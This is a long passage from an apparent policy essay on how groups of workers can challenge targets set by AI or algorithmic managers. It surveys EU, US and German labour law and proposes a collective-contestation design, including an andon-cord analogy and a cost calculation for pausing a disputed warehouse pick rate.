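Article 9 of the directive requires a platform to explain its automated systems in writing and in plain language. The explanation must cover the main parameters, their relative importance and how a person's behaviour affects the result. Workers get a short version by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions. Their representatives get a detailed version before the platform starts using the system. Deliveroo's Italian riders never saw the exact formula behind their scores, but under this rule they would at least have learned how much missing a Saturday affected them.

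The same article lets workers transfer the data they generate, including their ratings, to somebody else free of charge. Couriers could use this right to pool their records through a union.

Some US states have similar rules for warehouses. California's quota law, in force since 2022, applies to employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. These employers must give each worker a written description of every quota and the penalty for missing it. A worker who thinks a quota broke the law can request 90 days of their own speed data. New York's law also lets workers request combined figures for colleagues in similar jobs. These are more useful to a group because they show whether a target is hard for one picker or for nearly everyone.

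California's best-known enforcement case shows that the notice requirement is the easiest part of a quota law to apply. In June 2024 the state's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million, or $100 for each of 59,017 violations at two warehouses. The violations were failures to give written notice of quotas, so the state did not have to prove that the pace had hurt anyone. Amazon appealed, arguing, as it had to the Senate committee, that it has no fixed quotas.

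### Consulting their representatives

Article 13 of the Platform Work Directive extends existing consultation rights to decisions that would introduce an automated system or substantially change its use. Workers' representatives can bring in an expert if they need one, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. Platforms must also seek workers' views when they assess the risks to personal data. Representatives have no veto under these rules, so a platform that listens to their objections and answers them has normally complied even if it goes ahead.

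Self-employed couriers have fewer rights under the directive. Article 15 lets their representatives receive information about the systems and request reviews, but only on matters of personal data protection, and the representatives have no right to be consulted under Article 13. Couriers may therefore first have to settle whether they are really employees. The directive presumes that they are if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform must then prove otherwise.

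Under American law, an employer's duty to consult its workers depends on whether they have a union. An employer whose workers have chosen a union must bargain with it over pay, hours and working conditions. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Katz* (1962) that an employer breaks this duty if it changes these terms during negotiations without bargaining over them. A unionised warehouse would usually have to negotiate before raising its target from 100 to 120, but if the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can impose its final offer. If the warehouse has no union, the 36 signers have no right to a meeting.

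### Reviewing decisions

Under Article 11, anyone who works through a platform can get an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported, and can discuss it with a contact person who has the competence and authority to do so. They can also request a review, themselves or through a representative, and the platform must send a substantive written reply within two weeks. Article 10 goes further and allows only a human being to suspend or close an account.

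Read literally, the directive can require a platform to correct a decision before its reply to the worker is due. The platform has two weeks to reply from the day it receives a request for review, but if the decision infringed somebody's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting it. Suppose a platform wrongly cuts a courier's access on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March. The correction is due by 15 March and the reply by 24 March. National laws could remove this mismatch by counting both periods from the request.

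Article 11 also deals with decisions one at a time. Forty couriers who dislike a new pay formula could each file a request, and a union could file the requests together, but the platform could answer each one by explaining how it had applied the formula correctly. Article 10 suits their complaint better because it requires the platform to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how its systems' decisions affect people's working conditions and equal treatment. The people doing this oversight must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The reviewers in the Uber dismissal case would have had to show that they had this authority in practice.

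Workers outside platforms have to rely on more general laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. The person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The 36 pickers might struggle to use this right. If the operations director approved the target of 120, software did not decide alone. Even if it did, a target that applies to everyone may not count as a decision about any particular picker until one of them gets a warning. If that picker contested the warning and won, the target would still be 120.

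The GDPR allows certain non-profit organisations to bring complaints on people's behalf, but the rights they enforce belong to individuals. As Aloisi and De Stefano point out, a system can handle personal data lawfully and still impose unreasonable targets. Perfect compliance with data protection law wouldn't resolve the pickers' complaint, which is about their shoulders.

The EU's AI Act treats many workplace systems as high-risk, including AI that monitors performance or allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. Employers will have to inform workers and their representatives before using one. People will also be able to ask for an explanation of certain decisions that seriously affect them, though again as individuals. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act has banned most uses of AI to infer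 workers' emotions since February 2025.

The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), notes that the Act imposes more duties on the companies that supply high-risk systems than on those that use them. The Act does not cover some systems. For example, a dispatch program that follows fixed rules may not meet the definition of AI, even if couriers find its instructions as hard to challenge as an AI system's.

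### Stopping or suspending a system

If an evaluation shows that a platform's system carries a high risk of discrimination, or that its decisions have infringed somebody's rights, the Platform Work Directive requires the platform to take the steps needed to prevent more such decisions. These include, "if appropriate", modifying the system or ending its use. The same duty applies when a single review reveals an infringement, so one courier's successful complaint can oblige a platform to fix a fault that affects thousands.

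This duty does not depend on how many people object. Even if every courier dislikes a pay formula, they have to show that it discriminates or breaks some other rule. Six people who can prove discrimination have a strong case even if their colleagues are content. Article 12 separately forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health, but it protects only workers the law treats as employees.

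The AI Act also requires a deployer to suspend a high-risk system, and tell the supplier and the authorities, if it has reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. Injury reports from 36 pickers could be such a reason. But the deployer makes the first judgement about its own system, and the duty will start only when the Act's other duties for high-risk systems do. Aloisi and De Stefano want the EU to require employers to suspend harmful systems whether or not the software counts as AI.

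For decades, section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act has required employers to get the works council's agreement before they introduce or use technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to any technology capable of monitoring employees, whatever the employer's purpose, so it covers software that logs each picker's scans.

If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation board. Each side appoints the same number of members, and they agree on an impartial chair or have a labour court appoint one. The chair votes only if the other members don't reach a majority. The board must weigh the interests of the business and of its employees, and its ruling takes the place of an agreement. Until then the employer may not use the system, and the council can ask a court to enforce this.

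The old arrangement therefore stays in place while somebody with authority decides, as it does when an AI manager pauses. The German version is safer because it takes effect before the new system starts, so nobody works at a disputed pace while the board deliberates. It also gives the employer a reason to want a decision, since the employer is waiting for the software.

This right has gaps that would matter to the pickers. It covers the monitoring technology, so a deployer whose scanners are already approved might be able to raise the target from 100 to 120 without fresh consent under that clause. The council would then have to rely on its separate rights over performance-related pay or over how the company carries out safety rules. The right also depends on having a council, which people who take their orders from an app may not be able to elect.

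The EU's 1989 framework directive on workplace safety protects workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. They don't need to wait for a council, a majority or a ruling. If a pallet blocks the fire exit and smoke is coming from a charging station, one picker can walk out, and the employer may not penalise them for it, even if the AI manager has scheduled them to work.

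Strained shoulders rarely meet that test, because no single pick is imminently dangerous. The law more often covers gradual injuries through general safety duties that an inspector has to enforce. New South Wales, in Australia, applies such a duty specifically to digital work systems. Businesses must ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the way these systems allocate work does not endanger workers. They must consider whether a system produces excessive workloads or unreasonable performance measures. Union officials who hold a safety entry permit and suspect a breach can demand access to the system, which might show how the target changed before the injuries began.

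American quota laws set a narrower limit. California forbids quotas that keep workers from taking their legal breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. A picker can therefore challenge a quota of 120 items an hour by showing that it leaves no time to walk to the toilet, which is far easier to prove than a link with injuries. Minnesota's law also requires the state to investigate a warehouse whose injury rate is at least 30 per cent above the industry average, even if nobody complains, which helps workers who are afraid to.

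### Refraining from reprisals

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. The Act would protect the 36 signers and pickers who walked out over the pace, even if their objections were mistaken. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), a company had fired seven workers for leaving a bitterly cold machine shop. The Supreme Court ruled in the workers' favour and held that it did not matter whether their decision to walk out was reasonable.

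The form of the protest does matter. The National Labor Relations Board has long held that employees who stay at work but deliberately slow down lose their protection. If the 36 pickers came to work and kept to 100 items an hour in protest, the employer could discipline them. It could not dismiss them for going on strike, but if they struck over pay or conditions, it could hire permanent replacements, and the strikers would then have to wait for vacancies.

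An AI manager that simply penalises low output would misjudge which workers the law protects. A lawful striker picks nothing, far less than somebody in an unprotected slowdown, and a worker with a sore back may pick the same amount as the person in the slowdown. Treating strikers' absences like any others could also unintentionally punish a protected strike, as the Bologna court found under Italian law.

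The Board's remedies are fairly weak. It can order an employer to reinstate people and pay their lost wages, but it can't impose a fine. For most of 2025 it also had too few members to decide cases. Even a favourable ruling may be of little value to a worker who needs next month's rent if it comes two years later.

The Act does not protect independent contractors, so it excludes most American couriers and ride-hailing drivers as long as the platforms can classify them that way. Contractors who jointly demand higher fares may even break competition law, which can treat them as rival businesses fixing prices. Some states have tried to protect these workers. In 2024, Massachusetts voters approved a law that lets ride-hailing drivers unionise and bargain under state supervision, as the drivers who rallied in Boston want to do.

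The Platform Work Directive protects both contractors and employees from punishment for complaining or starting proceedings under it. If a worker presents facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights, the platform must prove it had another reason. California's quota law similarly presumes retaliation when an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a complaint or a request for data.

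The directive also tries to protect workers before they object. Platforms must give workers a private way to contact one another and their representatives, and may not read the messages. They also may not process personal data to predict whether people will join a union or take collective action. That rule would make it hard to use couriers' personal data in a system like the one Amazon reportedly used to rank its sites by how likely workers were to organise.

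But these protections don't clearly cover a mass log-off. The directive's ban on dismissals covers only the rights the directive grants, which don't include a right to strike, so couriers would have to rely on national strike law, which often applies only to employees. The ban on prediction also wouldn't have covered Deliveroo's booking score, because the score didn't predict anything about strikes, so riders would still have had to challenge it as discrimination.

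### Laws still in preparation

The EU has promised wider rules in a Quality Jobs Act, but the European Commission had not proposed it by the end of November 2026. Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner in charge, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. There was no text on algorithmic management yet, but the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) gives the aims, which are to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring.

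*The EU Quality Jobs Act* (Angene, 2026) noted in August that the Commission had not said whether it would propose one directive or several measures. The European Trade Union Confederation complained that many of the options were non-legislative, though the Commission had earlier told Parliament it would answer its request with a legislative act, as Agence Europe reports. The Platform Work Directive took five years from proposal to the deadline for member states to implement it. At that pace, a law proposed in December 2026 would reach the pickers at the end of 2031.

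Software monitors the performance of 19 per cent of EU workers, allocates tasks to 18 per cent and sets working hours for 10 per cent, according to survey results in Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026). Most of the workers managed this way don't work for platforms.

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, has been negotiating a standard for platform work. In June 2025 its annual conference decided that the standard would be a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final talks for June 2026. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and normally takes effect a year after the second ratification, so one adopted in June 2026 could not bind any government before June 2027.

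California's legislature passed a broader bill on automated management, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in 2025. It would have made employers tell workers about such systems and stopped them from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it would burden even businesses that used harmless tools. The bill dealt mainly with decisions about individuals, so it would have helped a picker facing dismissal more than 36 pickers who wanted a lower target.

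### What employers object to

European employers object, much as Newsom did, that the rules would cover too much. Bitkom (2026), which represents Germany's digital industry, warns that the Quality Jobs Act could cover shift-planning programs that large firms have used for decades without harming anyone. New duties would make these programs more costly and discourage firms from adopting others. The German employers' federation, BDA (2026), adds that another law would fragment the rules further.

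BusinessEurope (2026) argues that the AI Act, the GDPR and existing labour law already form a comprehensive framework. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), an Oxford policy brief, concludes that existing rules leave the harms of algorithmic management largely unaddressed. Both positions have some basis in the law, but the pickers' case favours the Oxford view. Several laws apply to the scanners, but they give the 36 signers a procedure for disputing the target itself in only a few countries.

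A detailed explanation could weaken a platform's fraud checks and reveal trade secrets, such as its pay formula, to rivals. The directive requires platforms to disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, which is much less than the source code. It also allows courts to order the disclosure of confidential evidence if they have effective means of protecting it. The Amsterdam judges took a similar approach to Uber's secrets.

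Delay is probably the employers' strongest objection. The German conciliation board has no general deadline, so a council can hold up useful software for months, including software that would make the work safer. Consultation also suits a system that changes once a year better than one that recalculates its parameters every night. The directive requires consultation only for "substantial changes". That could sensibly mean a new kind of data, a new goal or a higher target, but not the nightly adjustments. The directive doesn't define the term, however, and until courts do, cautious platforms may consult too often and less cautious ones hardly at all.

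Bitkom itself proposes that regulation depend on what a system is for and how badly it could hurt people. A program that fills in a holiday calendar would then carry few new duties. One that sets the pace of physical work and issues warnings to workers who fall behind would probably not qualify for the same treatment.

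## How can an AI manager be built so that a group can challenge it?

Most rights that workers have against automated decisions let one person dispute one decision, and an appeal of that kind can succeed without changing the rule behind the decision. All 60 pickers could win appeals against warnings for slow work and still have the target of 120 the next day.

A single decision also usually contains too little information to reveal a problem. The crew member who wondered why the same colleague was always at the bar could not have learned the answer from one rota. If software assigned the bar at random among three people, the chance of a particular one of them getting it on at least 15 of 20 shifts would be about 1 in 6,000. A record of 20 shifts can therefore practically rule out chance, but there may still be a good reason for the pattern.

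Lee and colleagues add that the software had replaced many of the conversations in which workers used to ask questions and negotiate exceptions. But they have little evidence that workers want to challenge patterns. They interviewed 16 people, of whom six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in the management group. Only two of the management group were crew members, and the others were a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply-chain analyst. Interviews with two crew members are enough to show that the need exists, but not how common it is.

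### Five stages, and how each can fail

To challenge a decision, a group needs notice of it and the reasons for it, evidence, a forum, standards the forum will judge by, and a remedy. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a typical failure in each of these. The table applies these failures to the warehouse.

| Stage | Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Nobody gives a reason | The scanners switch from 100 to 120 overnight | Written reasons before the change |
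| Evidence | Nobody outside can check the reason | The deployer calls 120 achievable but releases no figures | Data, and a way to test the software |
| Forum | Workers have evidence but nowhere to take it | Only a shift supervisor will listen | A route to someone who can change the target |
| Standards | Reviewers can decide as they like | A panel calls 120 "reasonable" and closes the case | Criteria published in advance |
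| Remedy | A successful challenge changes nothing | The panel agrees, but the scanners still show 120 | A duty to correct the target by a set date |

Stewart argues that law and research concentrate on missing reasons and neglect the other four failures. To see how access to evidence might help, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 19 countries. Among the disputes that had ended, people who obtained evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, compared with 1 of 11 for people who obtained none. Good explanations did not seem to help by themselves, since people failed in all four cases where they received a detailed explanation but no evidence.

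As Stewart acknowledges, these figures do not show that having evidence causes cases to succeed. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win. Stewart also classified all the cases alone. But the only success without evidence came after a public outcry and pressure from legislators, which few pickers could bring about in a dispute over an hourly target.

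### Contestability and recourse

If a warehouse picker gets a warning for averaging 110 items an hour, the deployer could respond by explaining how to reach 120. Researchers call this recourse, which means leaving the decision in place and telling the person how to get a better result next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as forward-looking, whereas contestability is backward-looking and gives people grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. Recourse can even do harm, because if a pace of 120 strains shoulders, good advice on how to reach it will strain more of them.

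*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally defines contestability. Suppose the deployer wants to warn pickers who stop work without a good reason. It can't observe their reasons, so its software uses scanner data to estimate the probability that a picker had no good reason, and issues a warning if the estimate exceeds a threshold, say 0.8. The warning is "normatively contestable" if the picker had a good reason. It is "epistemically contestable" if the true probability, given correct data about the picker, does not exceed 0.8. In both cases, the picker can challenge the warning by the deployer's own standards, without having to persuade it to adopt new ones.

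Three kinds of evidence can justify overturning the warning. The data may be wrong, for example if the scanner recorded a four-minute gap as 40 minutes. The picker may have evidence that the software never considered, such as a first-aid record for that time. Finally, equally good models may give different results. If the deployer could just as well have used any of ten models, and only seven would issue the warning, then at least three of the ten are wrong, whichever answer is right. The warning therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being a mistake, unless the deployer has a good reason to prefer the model it chose. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that standard explanations of a model's behaviour, even combined with sound human intuitions, show only that the model makes errors somewhere near the picker's case.

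This account covers decisions about individuals and deliberately excludes challenges to the decision maker's own norms, but pickers who think 120 is too fast are disputing a rule that applies to everyone. Huang and Grote class questions about a whole system as "justification", and note that developers and decision makers then have to show that the system is reliable. Since only a person contesting a single decision has to find the error, there is a good argument for letting a group start a challenge before it can prove its case.

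Pickers could use the same three kinds of evidence to challenge a target if the deployer first stated its purpose, such as finding the fastest pace that doesn't increase injuries. They could show that the injury log was incomplete, submit accounts from crews that the system had ignored, or point out that equally sound calculations gave 104, 111 and 120. If the deployer never states a purpose, the pickers can't show that the target fails by the deployer's own standard, so a contestable system has to require a stated purpose.

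### A working design

Researchers have been developing contestable AI for some years. Lee and colleagues cite some of this work, including a 2023 design framework by Alfrink and colleagues, but observe that it often treats the worker as the audience for the system's account. A group also needs to put together its own account. The design that follows from this combines published proposals with some new parts. It has not been tested as a whole, and its numbers are starting points.

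Workers send their complaints to an intake office, which could belong to a union, a works council or an outside body that both sides accept, provided the deployer can't read its files. Each complaint records the instruction in dispute, when and where it caused a problem, what happened and what the worker wants. Software then suggests which complaints belong together. It can match simple details, such as the same target and kind of injury within 30 days, while a language model looks for less obvious connections, such as between "sore shoulder" and "my arm goes numb".

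A person checks these suggestions, and the office asks each worker before adding their complaint to a group. The office keeps the original dates and wording so that reviewers can tell separate reports from signatures on a shared text. Grouping may be especially useful in warehouses. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) found little collective action among warehouse workers under algorithmic management. Workers relied instead on individual tricks, such as logging out and in again to get an easier task.

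To verify signatures, the office needs a list of everyone who works to the contested target. It sends each of them a single-use signing code, whether or not they have complained, so having a code doesn't reveal who complained. The deployer learns the number of valid signatures but not who signed.

A single office with all the names could leak them, so several independent organisations could share control of the list. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes such a system for victims who fear retribution. Each person decides in advance how many others must make a matching allegation before the system discloses theirs. Until then, nobody can read it unless a majority of the organisations collude. In the same way, a picker could make their signature count only if ten colleagues also sign. The published system reveals everyone's identity once enough allegations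 match, but a group disputing a target can usually send a spokesperson instead.

Within five working days, the group's representatives receive the target's history, its stated purpose and the data and formula behind it. They also get figures for pick rates, injuries, warnings and resignations by shift and aisle, without names. They can also test the software. Stewart proposes giving individuals 30 days to request access and up to 50 queries. Organisations would have to keep logs for three years and run the tests on the version that made the decision. The pickers could use their queries to find out what target the software would set without the fastest crew, or with the output of people who later quit. Since a deployer could make the test version behave better than the real one, an outside inspector should sometimes compare the two. Representatives can also check the results against workers'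 own records. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) reports that platform workers have already analysed such records with researchers.

A panel of three reviews the challenge. The deployer and the workers each choose a member, and those two agree on a chair whom neither side can dismiss alone. The panel can set a new target, and it decides within two weeks, the time EU law gives platforms to answer an individual's request for review. The panel has to change the target if corrected data would produce a different one, if new evidence shows that the target defeats its stated purpose, or if the target breaks a law or an agreement. If equally sound calculations give different results, the deployer has to justify using the highest.

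All 60 pickers then receive the decision, including the number of signatures, the evidence, the reasons and any dissent. It gives the date of any change and names the person responsible for making it. This matters because *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) found that success was often partial or reversible in the 43 challenges to AI systems it studied. Some institutions denied responsibility or played down the harm, while others restricted complaints, delayed or made strategic concessions. The researchers chose well-documented cases, so they can't say how common each tactic is. They advise treating the promised change as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. In the warehouse, the intake office would check the scanners on the due date and again after 30 and 90 days. The new target belongs in the scheduling system's settings, not in an agent's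 notes, where Luna's handbook got lost.

While the panel works, nobody receives a warning for missing the contested target. This removes the most immediate threat to the pickers and keeps the rest of the warehouse running. A named manager has until the end of the next shift to decide whether to return the target to 100 until the panel finishes. Car factories offer a tested solution for when that manager never replies.

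### The andon cord

On Toyota's assembly lines, any worker who notices a problem can pull a cord or press a button. This lights up the worker's station on a signboard called an andon and calls a team leader. The line keeps moving until the end of the current work cycle, which leaves perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog (2026), a site run by the manufacturing consultant Mark Graban. It then stops automatically unless the leader and the worker have fixed the problem and pulled the cord again.

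Toyota workers don't need permission to stop the line, and it also stops if they pull the cord for help and nobody comes. With most AI managers, by contrast, an instruction stays in force until someone answers the objection. Toyota workers can pull the cord when they fall behind, as well as for defects and machine faults, whereas a picker who falls behind may get a warning.

A cord is of little use if people don't pull it. *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), a BBC report, found that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled it 2,000 times a week. Workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week, which the report attributed to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The Toyota figure is uncertain, since Gemba Academy, citing the plant's virtual tour, gives 5,000 pulls a day, but either figure is far higher than Ford's.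 The BBC did not report how many faults occurred at each plant, but a difference in workers' willingness to report faults is a much more plausible explanation for a thousandfold gap than a difference in the number of faults.

Besides mistrust, Dearborn had trouble keeping people free to respond to workers. Jeff Liker, who has written several books on Toyota, told Graban that Ford had put real effort into the system. *2,000 vs. 2* (Lean Blog, 2007) recounts that Ford created team leaders who stayed off the line so that they could respond. Its finance department then compared the plant with one that built similar trucks without them, and threatened to abolish the role unless its value was proven. *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (Lean Blog, 2026) reports that the role later disappeared. It also quotes an anonymous employee of Hino, then a Toyota subsidiary,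 who complained that team leaders were too busy covering other people's stations to help. Graban argues that workers often go quiet because they spoke up and nothing happened, not only out of fear.

An employer who wants people to use a cord to report problems therefore has to pay for somebody with time to respond, treat pulls as a normal part of the job, and fix the problems they reveal. In a warehouse, any picker could press a button to report a jammed conveyor or a blocked aisle. The AI manager would call a free supervisor, stop sending people to that spot if nobody came, and not count the lost minutes as idle time for anyone.

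A target needs a slower version of the cord. A team leader can often fix a loose seatbelt in seconds, but nobody can establish that quickly whether a pace injures people. The cord was also never a means of slowing the line permanently. Its default does carry over. If the named manager hasn't answered a verified group challenge by the end of the next shift, the target returns to 100. The manager can keep it at 120 by giving a good reason before then.

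### What could go wrong

Signing codes stop an outsider from typing 36 names under a petition, but they don't stop a crew leader from standing over a colleague while they sign. The office could let people change their answer in private until the challenge closes, and count only the last one. Pressure would then achieve little, because the person applying it couldn't check the final answer. This would also help someone whose supervisor has told them not to sign. However, the office would have to keep a record linking each person to their answer for a few days, and a leak during that time would reveal everyone's answers.

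A minimum number of signatures keeps out trivial complaints, but it can also block complaints from the people in most danger. If a challenge needed support from 20 per cent of the workforce, or 12 pickers, the six who work in the aisle with heavy goods could not bring one on their own, even if all six agreed. The office should therefore measure support among the people exposed to the problem, and accept safety claims from any number of workers. Reviewers would then have more cases, including weak ones. Signatures can also identify everyone in a small group, as six would in an aisle with six workers. The office could say only that a claim came from that aisle, but the panel would then know less about how many people support it.

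A language model that condenses 36 statements could turn "I can't lift my arm" into "some discomfort". *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2026), by Hu, Cao and colleagues, describes workshops with 23 managers and workers on AI stand-ins for managers. Participants thought such agents could carry information between levels of a company, but worried about trust and authenticity. They were discussing imagined systems, so the workshops can't show how accurately real ones would pass on a complaint. It is safest for the group's spokesperson to approve any summary, and for the panel to receive the original statements with it. At 200 words each, the statements would take each panel member about half an hour to read. Their details may also identify the writers, so the signers would need to check them before the panel receives them.

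Reviewers who approve every target are harder to detect, because a well-run warehouse may have few targets that should be reversed. The office could occasionally give them a test case with a known error, such as a target that the software calculated from the wrong week's data. A reviewer who spots half of such errors would miss ten in a row only about one time in a thousand, so ten straight misses would be a strong reason to replace that reviewer. Test cases take time away from real ones. A single warehouse would also have too few disputes to hide ten test cases among them, but several employers could share a pool of reviewers.

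Even if the names stay secret, an AI manager might identify the organisers from chat messages, badge records and who takes breaks with whom. Workers should be able to sign on their own phones or on paper, away from the company's network. The office should release totals only once a day, since a total that rose at 2.03 p.m. could identify the only person on a break at that time. The deployer would also have to block the AI manager from searching messages and location data for signs of organising, and pay an outside auditor to check who has used those records. The deployer would lose some information that might help it investigate theft or harassment. A supervisor could still watch who meets in the car park, so workers would also need legal protection from reprisals.

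### The 60 pickers

On the day the target rises to 120, the AI manager logs the old and new figures, the software version, the stated purpose of the change and the name of the person who approved it. Over the next two weeks, nine pickers separately tell the intake office about sore shoulders. The office asks whether they want to combine their complaints. They agree and draft a statement, and 36 of the 60 pickers sign it.

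The office passes the AI manager the statement and the total, but no names. The AI manager sends both to the operations director and the panel, along with the dates of the nine earlier reports, the injury log, and pick rates from before and after the change. It adds that the views of the other 24 pickers are unknown. The workers' representatives receive the same file and the means to test the software.

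Every picker's scanner then shows this message: "36 of the 60 people working to this target have challenged it. The operations director has until 6 a.m. tomorrow to decide whether to keep the target at 120 for now. If the director does not decide by then, it returns to 100. A panel will make the final decision within two weeks. Until then, nobody will receive a warning for picking fewer than 120 items an hour. This system has no record of who signed."

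## When should an AI manager continue, escalate, pause or defer?

An AI manager should escalate nearly every collective objection, because telling someone with authority takes little effort. Whether it should also pause the contested instruction or continue with it depends on how serious and how likely the possible harm is, whether anyone can undo it, and how badly a delay would affect other people. It should defer to the group only on matters that somebody with authority has already left to the group.

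### Continuing

Unionised workplaces in North America have long had a rule that favours continuing: "work now, grieve later". An employee who thinks an order breaks the collective agreement has to obey it and then file a grievance, a formal complaint that may go to an independent arbitrator. In *Matter of Ferreri v. New York State Thruway Auth* (1984), the New York Court of Appeals applied the rule to a man who had refused an overtime shift clearing snow from midnight to 8 a.m. The court said employees must obey even if they have substantial reason to believe that the order violates the agreement.

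Letter Carrier Connection, a site for American postal workers, quotes a 1944 ruling that an industrial plant "is not a debating society". CUPE 4094, a branch of a Canadian public-sector union, explains that neither the union nor the employer can be the final judge of whether someone has broken their agreement. If an order stopped applying whenever somebody disputed it, objectors would win every dispute until an arbitrator ruled.

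The rule assumes that a grievance procedure exists and can put things right afterwards. The New York court recognised exceptions for unusual threats to health or safety and for orders that are indisputably beyond management's power. CUPE 4094 adds that the rule usually doesn't apply when the procedure can't provide adequate redress. A shoulder injury is one example, because an arbitrator can't undo it by awarding back pay.

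Continuing also fails when the objection contains new evidence. If nine pickers report sore shoulders, the deployer has information it lacked when it chose 120 items an hour, and an AI manager that always continues ignores it. Language-model agents tend to carry on too long even when nobody objects. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that coding agents made 39 more tool calls on average after they had collected enough evidence to stop, and that a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit.

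### Escalating

Escalation gives the decision to a person entitled to make it, so the AI manager doesn't have to judge correctly which side should prevail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating whenever an agent's chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds the agent's budget. Imposing a pace of work that may cause lasting injuries would qualify. In *Knowing When to Stop*, giving agents an explicit tool for escalating made them stop sooner but created a risk that they would hand over faults they could have fixed.

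However, if an AI manager only escalates, the target stays at 120 until someone answers. The pickers get a polite message but still have to work at the same pace, and the deployer can claim for months that it is looking into their objection.

The person who should answer may also be busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human, who is only sometimes available and answers one question at a time. It proves that no rule that ranks the agents by scoring each one separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others that are waiting. An operations director with forty messages can't tell where the pickers' petition belongs among them unless it describes the harm a day's delay might cause.

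The agents in that model can keep working while they wait for an answer, so asking early causes little delay. But they continue only with work that doesn't depend on the answer, whereas in the warehouse the disputed work itself continues.

### Pausing

A pause may lose the deployer some output for a few days, but fewer people will get hurt if the pickers are right. The lost output also gives the deployer a reason to decide quickly.

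If an AI manager paused whenever a group objected, though, any group would have a veto. The 36 signers could block every change they disliked by sending a new petition each week. Pausing may also restore a more dangerous instruction. Suppose the deployer has just cut the target from 120 to 100 because of injuries, and the fastest pickers object because they have lost a bonus. An AI manager that paused automatically would put the target back to 120.

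### Deferring

People who do a job often understand it best, and granting their request ends the dispute at once. If a crew wants to take its breaks in a different order and nobody else is affected, the AI manager may as well agree, provided the deployer lets crews arrange their own breaks.

If the AI manager deferred on the target, the other 24 pickers would have to work at the signers' pace, and the deployer and its customers would bear the consequences. As discussed earlier, the signers have no authority to make that decision for them. An AI manager that always deferred would also have no reason to stop at a target of 100 if the group asked for 60.

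### The cost of waiting a week

Suppose, to use invented figures, that returning to the old target for a week costs the deployer $6,000. With 60 pickers each working 40 hours, the warehouse picks 48,000 fewer items that week, so the cost is 12.5 cents for each item not picked. Suppose also that if the faster pace is unsafe, a week of it causes injuries with an expected cost of $40,000.

Let p be the probability that the pace is unsafe. Continuing for a week costs $40,000 × p on average, while pausing costs $6,000 whether or not the pickers are right. Pausing is cheaper when p is greater than 6,000/40,000, or 0.15.

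| Probability that the pace is unsafe | Expected cost of continuing | Cost of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $2,000 | $6,000 |
| 0.15 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| 0.27 | $10,800 | $6,000 |
| 0.97 | $38,800 | $6,000 |

The earlier calculations gave a probability of 0.97 if the pickers judged independently and 0.27 if five crews each followed a leader. Pausing is justified in both cases, so the AI manager doesn't have to find out who copied whom before pausing. At 0.27, pausing is worthwhile as long as a week of injuries would cost more than about $22,000.

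The deployer's estimate before the petition was 0.2, already above 0.15. On these figures, the deployer should have checked the pace before imposing it on everyone. The petition gives somebody a reason to do the calculation the deployer skipped.

A smaller pause can be even better. If only the six pickers in the aisle with heavy goods are at risk, returning just those six to the old target might cost $600 a week and avoid $4,000 of injuries if they are right. The pause is still worthwhile if the probability that they are right is above 0.15, and their reports raised that probability to 0.74.

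Now suppose the dispute is about a new pay formula, and keeping the old one for another week would cost the deployer $6,000. If a reviewer later finds the new formula wrong, the deployer can repay every picker with interest. The only remaining losses from continuing would be those that repayment can't fix, such as overdraft fees, perhaps $1,000 in total. The threshold would be 6,000/1,000, or 6. No probability can exceed 1, so the AI manager should continue while escalating.

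This holds only if the deployer has promised to repay and keeps a record of what it owes each person. If a picker would lose their flat over a missing $100, repaying the money later would not fully make up for the loss, so the AI manager should escalate that case as urgent.

The AI manager still needs permission to act on the calculation, but an agent that can't edit targets should include the figures when it recommends a pause. Delay can also harm people outside the warehouse. If the parcels contained medicines, patients would have to wait for them, and a pause might do far more than $6,000 of harm.

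### What the sum leaves out

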